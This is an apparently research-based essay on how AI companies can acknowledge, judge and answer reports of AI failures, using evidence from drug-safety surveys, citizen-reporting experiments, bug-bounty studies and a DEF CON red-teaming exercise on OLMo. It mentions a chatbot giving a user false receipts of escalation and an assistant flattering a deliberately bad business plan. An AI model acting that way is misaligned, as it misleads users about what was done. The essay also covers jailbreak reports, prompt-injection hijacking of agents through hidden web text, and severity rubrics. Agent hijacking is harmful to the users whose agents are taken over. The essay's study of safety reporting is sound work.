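Feedback looks much more effective in surveys than in trials. Sandberg, Salminen and colleagues (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives*, asked 132 health professionals what would most increase reporting and let them pick more than one answer. Fifty-six people (42%) chose feedback, while 78% chose training in what, how and where to report. Three-quarters of the respondents were pharmacists. Respondents chose to answer an invitation that trade unions sent to their members, so people with an interest in the subject were probably overrepresented. Forty-two per cent had never reported a side effect, which means that many respondents were guessing how they would react to a reply.

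In *Adverse event reporting practices in drug-resistant tuberculosis facilities across South Africa* (2023), Gaida, Davids and Sewpaul interviewed 164 health workers at ten specialised facilities. Of those who had reported a side effect, 86.2% said they had received no feedback from a regulator. Of everyone interviewed, 95.7% said such feedback would encourage them to report.

In the same interviews, 99.4% of participants agreed that reporting was important and 98.8% accepted a personal obligation to do it, yet 52.4% had not completed a single form in the previous six months. Some may have seen nothing to report, but the gap between attitudes and reporting is a good reason not to treat the 95.7% as a forecast. Training and seeing the effects of reports on patient care also scored above 95%, so the question did little to identify which measures would work best.

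Some reports got no feedback because they never made it from the hospital to the regulator; 34.8% of participants said they left the completed form in the patient's medical folder. Similarly, a support agent at an AI company might close a complaint without passing it to the safety team, and rewriting the safety team's replies wouldn't help that reporter.

A survey in Ghana provides only weak evidence that feedback increases actual reporting. Asiamah, Akuffo and colleagues (2022), in *Spontaneous reporting of adverse drug reaction among health professionals in Ghana*, found that the odds of having reported a side effect were 2.4 times as high among professionals who received prompt feedback from the regulator. But they scored each person on four items, one of which was having received feedback, and counted those with at least three points as having reported. This scoring made people with feedback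 more likely to count as having reported. When they adjusted for other factors, feedback was not among the factors significantly associated with reporting, but training was.

### Teaching through an automatic reply

The Swedish doctors' fuller reply required extra work from a drug information centre. Software can do some of that work, as the British wildlife project BeeWatch showed. Members of the public send it photographs of bumblebees and try to identify each one from the 22 species found in the UK. An expert checks each photograph, and software then writes the sender an email.

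van der Wal, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *The role of automated feedback in training and retaining biological recorders*, compared two versions of this message. The plain version thanked the sender and gave the correct species. The explanatory version also dealt with the sender's mistake. It listed the body parts on which the two species look alike, to show that the confusion was understandable, and then described the differences that tell them apart. When the sender was right, the message was shorter and pointed out the features that distinguish the species from others.

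In the first experiment, 48 biology students with no experience of bumblebees identified 20 photographs in one sitting and received a message after each answer. By the end, students who saw explanations were almost 20 percentage points more accurate than those who did not. In a second experiment, students were asked to identify 50 photographs over five weeks. The final gap in accuracy was 12 percentage points (P = 0.07 for the difference in learning). Of the students who got explanations, 58% dropped out, compared with 72% of the others.

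The dropout result is uncertain. The percentages correspond to 22 dropouts among the 38 students in the explanation group and 26 among the 36 in the other group. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 36 percentage points fewer dropouts with explanations to 7 points more. Van der Wal and colleagues also report that the explanation group completed 61% of its possible identifications and the other group 55%, with a P value below 0.001. However, that calculation treats 3,700 possible identifications as independent, although they came from only 74 people. The study is better evidence that explanations improve accuracy than that they keep people involved.

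The researchers then randomly assigned BeeWatch's real users to receive the plain message, the explanatory one, or an explanatory one with added facts about the species' habitat and season. In a survey months later, 64% of those who got either explanatory message found the feedback very useful, against 47% of those who got the plain message. More than half of the plain-message group wanted more feedback. The added facts did not change how many people found the message very useful. Only 16% of users answered the survey, and it measured their opinions rather than how many photographs they sent afterwards.

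Which species a bumblebee belongs to is a factual question, and in BeeWatch an expert answered it before the software wrote an explanation. Staff at an AI company may disagree about whether an answer broke a policy. BeeWatch is therefore evidence for automating the explanation after a person has made the judgement, but it does not show that software can be trusted to make the judgement.

Few projects have followed its example. JNCC, which advises the UK government on nature conservation, asserts in *Designing personalised feedback to inspire biological recorders* (2025) that informative replies improve the data and keep contributors engaged. It also notes that wildlife recording has extensive systems for collecting the public's observations but lacks the infrastructure to send informative replies.

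### Choosing the first reply

An AI developer can answer a report with an automatic receipt, a reply written by a person, or a reply that teaches the reporter something. Staff can research each informative reply individually, or software can assemble it from explanations that staff select. The times below are invented to illustrate how the options compare.

| First reply | Staff time per report | Staff time per 1,000 reports | Evidence that it changes reporting |
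|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic receipt | None | Set-up only | No comparison with silence in these trials |
| Short personal reply | 5 minutes | 83 hours | No trial separates it from other measures |
| Individually researched reply | 30 minutes | 500 hours | Swedish trial: more doctors returned, by an uncertain margin |
| Selected explanation, assembled by software | 2 minutes | 33 hours | BeeWatch: better accuracy, uncertain effect on dropout |

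An automatic receipt takes so little effort that a developer should send one even without proof that it makes people more likely to report again. It can include a copy of the report, a reference number and an address for adding details, all of which help if the reporter needs to write again. A false receipt, like the ones ChatGPT gave Allan Brooks, is worse than none because the person stops looking for another way to get help.

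Having a person write the reply does not guarantee a better one, as Brooks found with OpenAI's support staff. Staff time is better spent on reports that need a person to understand them, such as those where someone may be in danger or where the company needs a missing detail to reproduce the problem.

Asking for that detail is itself a reply, and it shows that somebody has read the report. Of the 77 Finnish professionals who had reported a side effect, 19 had received a request for more information. About half of the 19 felt positive about it, some because they were glad to know someone had noticed their report, and two felt negative. Sixteen said such requests had not affected, or would not affect, their willingness to report. The group is tiny, but its answers give no sign that a sensible question discourages people from reporting. Sandberg and colleagues add that respondents wanted these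 requests soon after reporting, while they still remembered the case. Bug hunters also complain about slow replies, though they are usually waiting for a decision.

Asking the reporter a question can also improve the report the company already has. This matters for ordinary users, who may never have another failure to report and so have little use for advice on future reports.

Individually researched replies make more sense for people who report often. The Swedish trial's central estimate was that about six fuller replies led one additional doctor to report again. If each reply took half an hour to prepare, that would be roughly three hours of work per additional returning reporter, which is worthwhile if the person finds serious flaws. At the bottom of the confidence interval, it would take more than 130 replies and nearly 70 hours. A developer could start with its most productive reporters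 and extend the practice only if those reporters return more often than similar people who get the standard reply.

For most other valid or nearly valid reports, the BeeWatch method is more practical. During triage, staff could mark what was useful in the report and what was missing, and software could turn those marks into a few sentences of advice about reporting, like the explanations BeeWatch sent. A reporter might learn that the screenshot showed the harmful answer clearly, but that staff also need the model's name and the earlier messages in the conversation.

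The Swedish doctors instead got information about the drug that they could use with their next patient. Similarly, a developer could tell an AI user that the failure is already known, when it tends to happen and how to avoid it in the meantime. Nobody has compared the effects of giving practical information like this with those of giving advice on reporting. The advice seems more likely to improve the next report, and the practical information more likely to make the reporter feel that writing in was worthwhile, so a short reply could reasonably include a sentence or two of each.

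Replies to jailbreak reports need more caution, because explaining why an attempt failed could help the sender, or anyone the sender shows the reply to, succeed next time. Staff can still say which details the report lacked and whether the problem was already known, without describing the safeguard that stopped the attempt.

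## Judging a report and explaining the verdict

After acknowledging a report, a company's staff have to decide whether it describes a real flaw and how serious the flaw is. Bug hunters rate slow replies and disappointing verdicts as their biggest difficulties. Explaining a rejection might improve the reports people send next. The most direct evidence comes from a two-day event at a hacking conference, where reports improved after the judges gave feedback. However, every participant could get that feedback, so there was no comparison group.

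### From report to decision

Staff usually begin triage of an AI failure by trying to reproduce it. They need the exact prompt and any earlier messages in the conversation. To run these on the same system, they also need to know the model, its version and how the reporter accessed it, because a model can behave differently in the company's own app, through its programming interface, or inside another firm's product with extra instructions and filters. If the reporter doesn't know the version, staff may be able to work it out from the date of the conversation.

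Staff can ask for missing information before they decide. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug...*, studied the maintainers who do similar work for open-source software. They asked 51 maintainers to list the benefits and difficulties of reviewing reports, then had 90 maintainers rate the items and interviewed 17. Seven interviewees said the best reports included a working demonstration of the weakness. Others had received unclear instructions or, in one case, a corrupted screenshot. One described going back to reporters to ask what steps they had followed and whether they could send a screenshot or video.

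Next, staff set the severity. Reporters often suggest one, and 11 of the 17 maintainers had received reports that exaggerated it. Seven had noticed that these reports assumed the attacker already had an administrator's powers. One said that reporters would "check off all the maximums" to see whether a high rating would be accepted. But six interviewees found reporters' ratings accurate or nearly accurate, so staff cannot simply ignore them.

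Finally, staff compare the behaviour with what the company has said its system should do, and send a decision notice. The notice is most useful if it identifies the step at which the report failed, because a reporter can't work out what to do next from "not applicable". The reporter needs to send better instructions if staff could not reproduce the finding, but needs to argue about the policy if staff reproduced it and consider the behaviour acceptable.

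### Failures that come and go

Ordinary software usually does the same thing when given the same input, so one careful attempt to reproduce a bug often shows whether it exists. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random. If a failure occurs in 10% of runs, a staff member who tries the prompt ten times has about a 35% chance of never seeing it. They would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, or 299 if it occurs in 1% of runs.

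OpenAI requires an attack to work at least half the time only if it uses someone else's text to hijack a user's agent, but *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* treats this as a rule for the whole Safety Bug Bounty. The paper also quotes more flexible wording from the programme's terms, under which OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" if their impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke.

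A high threshold makes reports quick to check and repairs easier to test. If an attack worked half the time and then fails 20 times in a row after a change, the change has almost certainly helped. An attack that worked 2% of the time would have about a two-thirds chance of failing 20 times in a row even without any change.

The forum author gives the example of a terrorist group seeking help with a weapon to support the objection that a single success can be enough. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 99%. An attacker who hides text on a web page doesn't even need to retry. If 10,000 agents read the page and the text hijacks 1% of them, about 100 users are affected.

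The objection is persuasive for severe harms, but less so for an occasional rude answer. A company could require a lower success rate when the possible damage is greater, which OpenAI's more flexible terms seem to allow. It should also run enough tests to measure the rate properly. An attack that works 60% of the time will succeed in fewer than five of ten runs about one time in six, so staff who relied on ten runs would often wrongly reject it. With 100 runs, they would make that mistake less than 2% of the time. If the company also gave the reporter the count, such as 3 successes in 40 runs, the reporter could check whether staff had tested the same thing.

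Repeating one prompt shows how reliably that prompt causes the failure, but not whether similar prompts cause it too. A company may need to test similar prompts before it can say whether it has a wider problem or one bad answer.

### What counts as a flaw

Hackers and judges argued over this distinction at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas in August 2024. Over two days, 495 people tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*). Judges from the institute and UL Research Institutes, its partner on safety, paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. They considered whether a problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted OLMo's documentation, which the organisers had deliberately filled with claims no model could meet.

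Many participants were used to computer security, where one working demonstration can prove a weakness exists, and they sent single prompts that had produced a harmful answer. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the participant had given one example of a known type of failure without showing a systematic flaw. A single failure, like one junk email getting past a spam filter, did not prove that the documentation overstated how well the system worked.

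The judges responded to these reports by changing the rules during the first day. They began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then submitted so many single jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying $50 for them at the end of that day. Volunteers also helped participants fix their reports and took their side in discussions with the judges.

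McGregor and colleagues follow one security engineer through these changes. He was frustrated when the judges rejected his single prompts, benefited from the $50 awards, and was frustrated again when the judges excluded jailbreaks. After several conversations with them, he produced systematic demonstrations that won him two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, bringing his total to $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he needed both the small early awards and the stricter rule that followed to get that far.

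The judges settled another case by changing the documentation. OLMo's makers had claimed that it supported all common uses of a language model, which a policy researcher took to include legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes got it wrong. The judges then added a statement that people should not use the model for legal advice. This corrected the claim, but OLMo could still give bad legal advice as easily as before to anyone who had not read the documentation.

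Some reports were about the test set-up. While reviewing them, the judges discovered that the organisers had connected OLMo to its safety filter with a more permissive setting than expected. Participants could not see this setting, so they could not tell whether they had found a weakness in the model, the filter or the connection between them. When a case required specialist knowledge, such as whether a chemical was dangerous or illegal, the judges consulted experts at the event.

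By the end, several participants were writing good reports, which McGregor and colleagues attribute partly to repeated feedback in person and online. But participants also had two days of practice, the judges changed the payments during the exercise, and the judges were assessing the results of their own advice. The exercise makes it plausible that explanations improve AI reports, but it doesn't show by how much.

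Advising people individually also took a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. The judges wrote standard replies for common problems and more tailored explanations for reports that had passed the early checks. For future events, the researchers recommend a report template and a public list of successful reports, perhaps with unsuccessful ones too, so people can see what the judges want before they start.

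### Disputes between reporters and reviewers

The engineer at DEF CON could walk over to the judges' table, whereas most bug hunters have to argue with a company in writing. For *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them about bounties. They condensed the answers into 54 factors, which 159 hunters rated in another survey. They also interviewed 24 hunters about their reasons.

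The researchers turned the ratings into scores by comparing how highly each hunter rated different factors. If two factors in the same group have scores *a* and *b*, the estimated chance that a hunter ranks the first above the second is *a* / (*a* + *b*).

When choosing a programme, hunters cared most about its scope (0.156), meaning the products and weaknesses it covers, followed by the expected reward (0.120). They rated money as the greatest benefit of bug hunting in general (0.191), with learning close behind (0.170) and reputation near the bottom (0.048). Eighteen of the 24 interviewees mentioned learning from other people's published reports. Hunters may therefore value a rejection that teaches them something more than a polite one that doesn't.

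Hunters' biggest difficulties were slow or missing replies (0.130) and dissatisfaction with the company's response, such as a lower severity grade or reward than expected (0.120). Under the model, there is only a 52% chance that a hunter would consider slow replies the worse problem. Managers who were hard to work with scored only 0.044, so hunters seem to mind them much less than slow replies or a disappointing response.

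Sixteen interviewees recalled disagreeing with a company's assessment, usually over whether the weakness counted, how severe it was, whether someone had already reported it, or whether they could publish it. Eight said managers had misunderstood reports. Five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying them. A written explanation may not remove that suspicion, because a dishonest company could write one, but evidence can help. Four hunters said that when a company rejected their finding as a duplicate, access to the original report reassured them that the company was not lying.

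These studies cannot show how many hunters leave because of bad verdicts. Akgul and colleagues asked the first group why they had left programmes, but merged the answers with the general complaints because the two overlapped heavily. They did not track whether anyone actually left. They found most of the people in the rating survey through recently published reports, so hunters who gave up after an early rejection were probably underrepresented. Two interviewees said they might not report a possible weakness if they expected an argument about scope. This suggests disputes can deter hunters from reporting, but measuring how many reports are lost would require records of what hunters did after different kinds of verdict.

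The maintainers in Ayala and colleagues' study had other complaints. The table lists the five highest-scoring difficulties for each group. Scores can be compared only within a group.

| Bug hunters | Score | Maintainers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or missing replies | 0.130 | Reporters focused on money or public credit | 0.141 |
| Disappointing verdicts | 0.120 | Pressure to review quickly | 0.113 |
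| Unclear scope | 0.082 | Difficulty testing repairs | 0.112 |
| Poor support from the bounty platform | 0.079 | Exaggerated severity | 0.096 |
| Duplicate reports | 0.078 | Poor or spam reports | 0.094 |

Maintainers rated lack of communication with hunters as the smallest of their 12 difficulties. A delay that leaves a hunter waiting for money may be a relief to a maintainer with other work to do. Three interviewees described hunters as pushy, and one worried that a hunter who got no immediate reply might publish or exploit the weakness. Another recommended telling hunters at the start how long a judgement could take, which would take almost no effort and address both sides' complaints.

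Ayala and colleagues recruited maintainers mainly through a platform that pays bounties on their behalf, and most of the maintainers had no background in security. A large AI company can hire specialists and set its own triage budget, so it has less excuse for slow or poorly informed verdicts.

### What people conclude from an unexplained decision

*Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) interviewed 25 social media users who had recently flagged a post, prioritising people from marginalised groups because they are more likely to encounter abuse online. Several interviewees said they became less likely to flag again when platforms ignored their flags or told them nothing about the result.

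They also made up their own explanations. Three assumed that a platform had removed a post when it stopped appearing in their feeds. Another suspected that Twitter automatically hid any account she flagged, which left her unable to check what had happened to it.

Some interviewees tried to predict which flags a platform would accept and didn't submit the others. One woman wanted Twitter to remove a post claiming that a sexual assault victim had lied, but she didn't flag it because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion. If she was wrong, Twitter missed a valid report. Similarly, an AI user whose report is rejected without explanation could conclude that the company doesn't care about that kind of failure, when the report only lacked a date or a screenshot.

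All the interviewees had flagged something within the past month, so none had completely given up on reporting. Their complaints also mixed together silence, unexplained decisions and posts that stayed up, so the interviews cannot show whether a good explanation would satisfy someone who still disagreed with the verdict.

Companies can explain some of their reasoning before anyone submits a report. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) asked 2,936 Americans to flag a post using one of 54 versions of a reporting form. Participants considered the process more transparent when the form displayed the platform's rules, and felt they had more of a voice when it included a box for their own comments. They rated only the experience of submitting a flag, but Shim and Jhaver cite earlier research in which openness about decision-making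 improved people's opinion of a system even when the decision went against them.

### Published criteria and private judgement

An AI company can show reporters its criteria only if it is willing to publish them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers' unpublished rubrics for jailbreaks differ, so one developer may dismiss a finding that another would put in its top category. Developers also grade the reports themselves, and they have a motive to grade findings too low because they like to advertise how well their models resist outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not measure how often this happens.

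Even a fixed test can leave room for discretion. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak in its private biology programme to $50,000. It may also pay smaller amounts for partial successes as it sees fit. A participant who receives a smaller award would find it hard to show that the amount should have been larger.

In 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Assessors score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. They add up the scores to reach a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last.

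If the jailbreak gives attackers no new capability, it is automatically level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious weakness in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell would have been severe then, but it would be level 0 today because every security scanner can detect the weakness. A researcher who knew only the grade might think the assessors had failed to reproduce the finding, when they had reproduced it and judged it harmless.

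Assessors may raise the final level above the calculated one but may not lower it. This prevents a company from overriding an inconvenient total, though it could still score the four parts too low, and Anthropic describes no way to appeal. Under the framework, a technique can score zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential, while one that is already public gets the full score. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but a company that based rewards on the total could pay people less for reporting responsibly. Such a company should leave discoverability out of the reward calculation.

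Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the framework and want developers to agree on similar ones for other catastrophic risks. They think a rubric should be detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and they would like independent experts to hear appeals.

Developers do have reasons to keep their criteria secret. If they publish the exact questions that a jailbreak must get a model to answer, people can tailor their attempts to those questions without finding a general weakness. A rubric with detailed examples of successful jailbreaks could help attackers. Public criteria may also encourage exaggeration, as the maintainers found when hunters claimed the maximum score on every part of the severity scale.

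A company's lawyers may also prefer a vague decision notice for a more self-interested reason. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that documenting a model's risks could later help people who sue the developer prove negligence, and a careful notice would add to that documentation.

The security concerns justify keeping test questions, working methods and details of safeguards private, but they are a poor reason to hide the general criteria or to refuse to say which criterion a report failed. For example, staff can safely tell a researcher that a finding gives attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

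### Two rejections of a weak report

Suppose an AI company receives the following report. The report, the replies and the test results are all invented.

> Your AI makes up court cases. I asked it about landlords keeping deposits and two of the cases it gave me don't exist. This is CRITICAL. People could lose in court because of this. Fix it.

The problem is real, and McGregor and colleagues mention two incidents in which lawyers gave courts documents containing cases that a chatbot had invented. But the report does not include the exact question, the model or the date, and the company already warns users about this failure. It could send a bare rejection:

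> Thank you for your report. We reviewed it carefully and decided it does not meet our criteria. We appreciate your help in making our products safer.

The user might conclude that the company does not mind its model inventing cases, or that nobody read the report. A more helpful rejection would say what staff did and what could change their minds:

> Thank you for telling us about the invented court cases. We didn't have your exact question, so we wrote five similar ones and ran each 20 times in the current version of our app. Nine of the 100 answers included a case that we could not find in court records. We are not accepting this as a new flaw, because we already warn in our user guide that about one in ten answers to legal questions may contain an invented case. We have added your report to our records of that problem, which we rate as moderate, not critical, because we tell people in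 the app to check every case before relying on it. We would reconsider if you found that the problem was worse than our guide says. The model might, for example, invent cases more often for a particular country, or keep presenting an invented case as real after you ask it to check. It would help to have your exact question, the date, the model name shown at the top of the screen, and how many of your attempts went wrong. In the meantime, we recommend checking any case in an official court database before you use it.

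The tests might take an employee an hour the first time. After that, the company could send a similar message to anyone else who reported invented cases, and update the figures when it changed the model. The user might still think that a product with a 9% failure rate should not answer legal questions at all, and would now have a figure to support that view. The policy researcher at DEF CON won a similar argument about OLMo.

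## Telling reporters what was fixed

People seem more likely to report again when their first report leads to a visible result. On the British street-repair website FixMyStreet, 18.2% of people reported again within a year if somebody marked their first problem as fixed, compared with 11.6% of other users. In a randomised experiment in Uganda, a city government received more reports when it acted on them and told residents it had done so, although many of the additional reports were unusable. Neither study separated the effect of the repair from the effect of hearing about it. Unlike road menders, AI developers often cannot tell whether a failure has gone or whether a particular report led to the change.

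### Potholes and second reports

FixMyStreet users mark a pothole, broken streetlight or similar problem on a map, and the site forwards the report to the local council. The council, the reporter or any other user can later mark the problem as fixed. In *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto analysed 399,364 reports that 154,957 people had sent since 2007.

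In the raw data, 24.1% of people with a recorded repair reported again, compared with 13.6% of the rest. But reporters had recorded about 80% of all repairs themselves, and people who return to update an old report are probably keener than those who don't. Sjoberg and colleagues therefore excluded everyone who had marked their own first problem as fixed. They counted a repair only if the council or another user recorded it within 35 days. To ensure that the repair came first, they counted a second report only if it came after those 35 days.

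This left 78,626 people, about 3,700 of whom had a recorded repair. The figures of 18.2% and 11.6% come from this group, after adjustment for the council, the date, the type of problem and whether the person had attached a photograph. The difference is one more returning reporter for every 15 repairs. More than 80% of people with a recorded repair did not come back, and most returning reporters had no recorded repair.

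People who write clear reports may get faster repairs and also be more likely to report again. The photograph is only a rough measure of how keen someone was. Other people may report small, common problems that councils can fix easily, but the estimated effect barely changed when Sjoberg and colleagues sorted the problems into 187 detailed categories. They do not claim to have proved that repairs cause people to report again. Their method may also understate the effect, because it counts more than 4,000 people whose repairs were recorded after day 35 as having had no repair.

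The site emailed reporters when somebody else marked their problem as fixed, so those reporters got both a repair and news of it. It also emailed people whose problems were still open after 28 days. Since both groups got an email, receiving one is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The size of a repair's effect on the total number of reports a person sends is less clear. Sjoberg and colleagues call it small, but their published coefficient (0.684) corresponds to almost twice as many reports over the rest of the first year.

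### Waste reports in Kampala

Keener reporters can get better service, so Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs (2019), in *Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma*, chose at random which areas got a response. They worked with the government of Kampala, Uganda's capital, and recruited residents to report on rubbish collection by text message. Over eight weeks in 2016, they sent 2,866 people 15 questions about waste in their neighbourhoods.

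In the areas chosen for a response, the city used the reports to draw up weekly action plans. Residents there received two to five extra texts a week, saying that the waste department had received their reports and used them in its plans. Staff also phoned them after a month. Residents in the other areas heard nothing about their reports, which the city did not see until the experiment ended.

The response had its largest effect on people who had joined in 2015 for an earlier round of reporting. They sent about 1.6 valid reports on average instead of 0.9, a 79% increase. Among people who joined in 2016, the share who sent at least one valid report rose from 34.4% to about 39%, but the total number of reports did not clearly rise. Across both groups, the gain was only 0.36 reports per person over the 15 questions.

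Buntaine and colleagues think the earlier recruits responded more because they had been reporting for longer and had more time to revise their beliefs about the city. The first round, in which the researchers did not test any response, may instead have left these people with low expectations. In the areas without a response, only 17.5% of the earlier recruits sent a report in 2016, half the rate among newcomers. The researchers did not randomise when people joined, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

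Usable reports increased in areas that got a response, but unusable ones increased by a larger percentage, so project staff had to discard or clean up a larger share of the reports from those areas. An AI developer that improves its outcome notices should therefore expect more triage work as well as more useful reports.

The additional texts might have worked only as reminders to answer the questions. Buntaine and colleagues checked this by excluding all reports that arrived after each week's messages, and the results hardly changed. They could not separate the effect of the messages from that of the clean-up work, because they had deliberately combined the two. They expected residents to distrust messages without visible improvements, and not to connect improvements with their own reports unless somebody told them.

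Everyone in the responsive areas received the same general messages about the action plans, and nobody got a detailed account of what had happened to their own report. This is encouraging for companies that cannot write to each reporter. But five weeks after the experiment, residents who had received a response trusted the government no more than the others did, and were no more willing to volunteer for another reporting scheme.

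### Hospitals, airlines and video games

People who report safety problems at work also want to know what happened next. For *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents*, Mishali, Sheffer and Negev (2025) interviewed 31 people in Israeli hospitals, medical device companies and the health ministry. One hospital risk manager said that staff report more when they see action. Another complained that the ministry responded to very few reports. A ministry official agreed that explaining what the ministry had done with each report would motivate people, but said "we just don't have the personnel".

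Some hospital staff found the device companies more helpful. A company might tell them that theirs was the third such event in four months and was under investigation worldwide. An employee of one company likewise wanted to know if a report was one of 800 similar ones. An AI developer could give reporters this kind of information long before it had a fix. These interviews are evidence of what people want, but the drug-safety surveys suggest that people's reporting may not match their stated attitudes.

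Hospitals more often publish general lessons than answer the person who reported. Of 23 hospital reporting systems described in medical journals up to 2009, more than 90% used newsletters or similar publications, while 39% told the original reporter about the outcome. The share among all hospital reporting systems may be lower, because the descriptions of these 23 all included ways of turning reports into improvements. One of the 23, at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, closed a case only after staff had told the reporter what they had done.

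The US Aviation Safety Reporting System relies almost entirely on publication to tell reporters about outcomes. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers send confidential reports to NASA, whose analysts may phone them for more details. According to NASA's *UAS Safety*, staff then remove the strip that identifies the reporter, stamp it with the date and mail it back as proof of submission. Because the report no longer carries a name, NASA cannot easily notify the reporter of the outcome later.

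NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that can correct hazards. It also publishes a newsletter, *CALLBACK*, and a searchable database of anonymised reports. It expected to receive more than 100,000 reports in 2023, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That was 52% more than in 2020, when the pandemic had reduced flying.

A reporting system can therefore attract many reports without telling each reporter the outcome. However, pilots have another reason to use this one. If they accidentally break a rule and report it within ten days, they may avoid a penalty, subject to NASA's published conditions. Most people who report an AI failure have no penalty to avoid, though a safe harbour could offer researchers similar protection.

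The video game company Blizzard tried individual notices on a much larger scale. In December 2017, it began telling Overwatch players, inside the game, when it had punished someone they had reported. The following month, the game's director, Jeff Kaplan, announced that abusive chat in competitive matches had fallen by 17% and reports had risen by 20%, according to Carpenter's *Toxic Overwatch players on YouTube beware*.

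If abuse really fell while reports rose, players had probably become more willing to report. But Blizzard had also recently let console players send reports for the first time, and Game Informer's *Blizzard Is Aggressively Pursuing Eliminating Toxicity In Overwatch* (2018) suggests this could explain a good part of the change. The notices also arrived with a holiday event that may have attracted more people to the game, and Blizzard had started warning badly behaved players. Kaplan's figures, as reported, don't include the number of players or the share of reports that were valid.

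It is also unclear how many players received feedback. In *Player Behavior in Overwatch* (May 2018), Blizzard admitted that a fault had prevented many players from receiving its thank-you messages for reports. It promised "more consistent" notices in a later update, *Defense Matrix*. A developer testing its own notices should first check that they arrive.

### Four honest outcome notices

Some companies tell reporters very little about outcomes. Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) announced a follow-up message confirming only that staff had processed a report under internal policies. Epic Games' *What happens when I report another player for bad behavior in-game?* warns players that support staff cannot tell them the consequences of a report. Game companies may want to protect the reported player's privacy. An AI developer usually has no such reason to be vague, since most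 reports concern its own product.

The developer does need to be careful about what it claims. The four notices below, including all the figures, are invented. In the first, a parent has reported that a safety setting for teenagers kept switching off:

> You were right that our teen safety setting switched off when your son changed the app's language. The app was resetting it by mistake. We fixed this in version 8.2, released on 3 March, and checked that the setting now stays on in all 41 languages. Yours was the first report of this problem, and it led to the repair. If the setting switches off again, you can reply to this message and we will reopen your report.

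The company can say "fixed" because it found the cause and removed it. It can also credit the report, because its staff had not known about the fault. Naming the version lets the parent check the repair and makes it easier to tell later whether the fault has returned.

Failures in a model's answers rarely have such a clear ending. A developer might retrain the model, change its instructions or add a filter, and find that the failure has become less common:

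> You told us that our assistant gave you an adult dose when you asked about medicine for a four-year-old. We wrote 50 similar questions and asked each one ten times. Before our latest change, 60 of the 500 answers gave a dose that was too high for a child. Afterwards, 15 did. The problem is not fixed, and we are still working on it. We advise against relying on the assistant for doses and recommend checking the leaflet or asking a pharmacist instead. We received 26 reports about this, including yours, and used them to decide which questions to test.

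The company should run this test on questions it did not use while making the change. Otherwise, it might only have taught the model to answer those particular questions, or blocked their exact wording. The result is also an estimate. Fifteen errors in 500 independent answers would be compatible with a true error rate of about 2% to 5%, and repeated answers to the same question make the uncertainty larger.

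A perfect score would not prove the problem was gone, since a rare failure might not appear in 500 answers. The company could honestly write "we no longer see this in our tests" and give the number of tests, but it should not promise that the failure cannot happen.

Sometimes a developer has changed nothing yet and intends to use the report in training a later model. The reporter in the next example had tested the assistant with a deliberately terrible business plan:

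> We agree that our assistant should not have praised your business plan. We would like to use your conversation to help train our next model. The current model has not changed and may still give undeserved praise. We do not know whether training on conversations like yours will help. Before we release the next model, we will test it on other flawed plans and send you the result, even if nothing has improved. If you do not want us to use your conversation, please tell us before 1 June, when training starts.

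The company need only tell this person how it used the conversation and whether the problem became less common. Saying "your report made our model better" would be misleading, because by the time the next model appears, the company will have changed much of its training data and perhaps its methods, so the model might have improved without the report. The company could measure how much the reports helped by training one version with them and another without them, but that would be expensive for a large model. It must also keep the submitted plan out of the later test, since a model could do well on a plan from its training data and still praise other bad ones.

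The last reporter, a teacher, wanted the assistant to stop writing school essays:

> We confirmed that our assistant will write a complete school essay, and we have decided not to change this. Many adults have good reasons to ask for an essay, and we cannot reliably tell which users are pupils. Schools can turn off essay writing in the version we sell to them. More examples of essays will not change our decision, but we would reconsider if you found that the school setting did not work. You are welcome to publish your report and this reply.

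This is a decision about what the product should do, and the company should not describe it as a technical problem. If a developer wants to fix something but does not know how, it should say so, because the reporter may have an idea or know somebody who does. A company that declines to change harmless behaviour also has little reason to ask for secrecy. Secrecy is a harder question when the flaw is dangerous, and the reporter then needs to know when they may publish.

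### Private notices and public summaries

The Israeli health ministry did not have enough staff to answer every report, but a developer can send one notice to everyone who reported the same flaw. If 160 valid reports concern a dozen flaws, staff can write 12 notices and have software send them. The main risk is sorting a report under the wrong flaw and telling someone that the company fixed a problem they never reported. Each notice should therefore describe the failure in enough detail for recipients to object if it isn't the one they reported.

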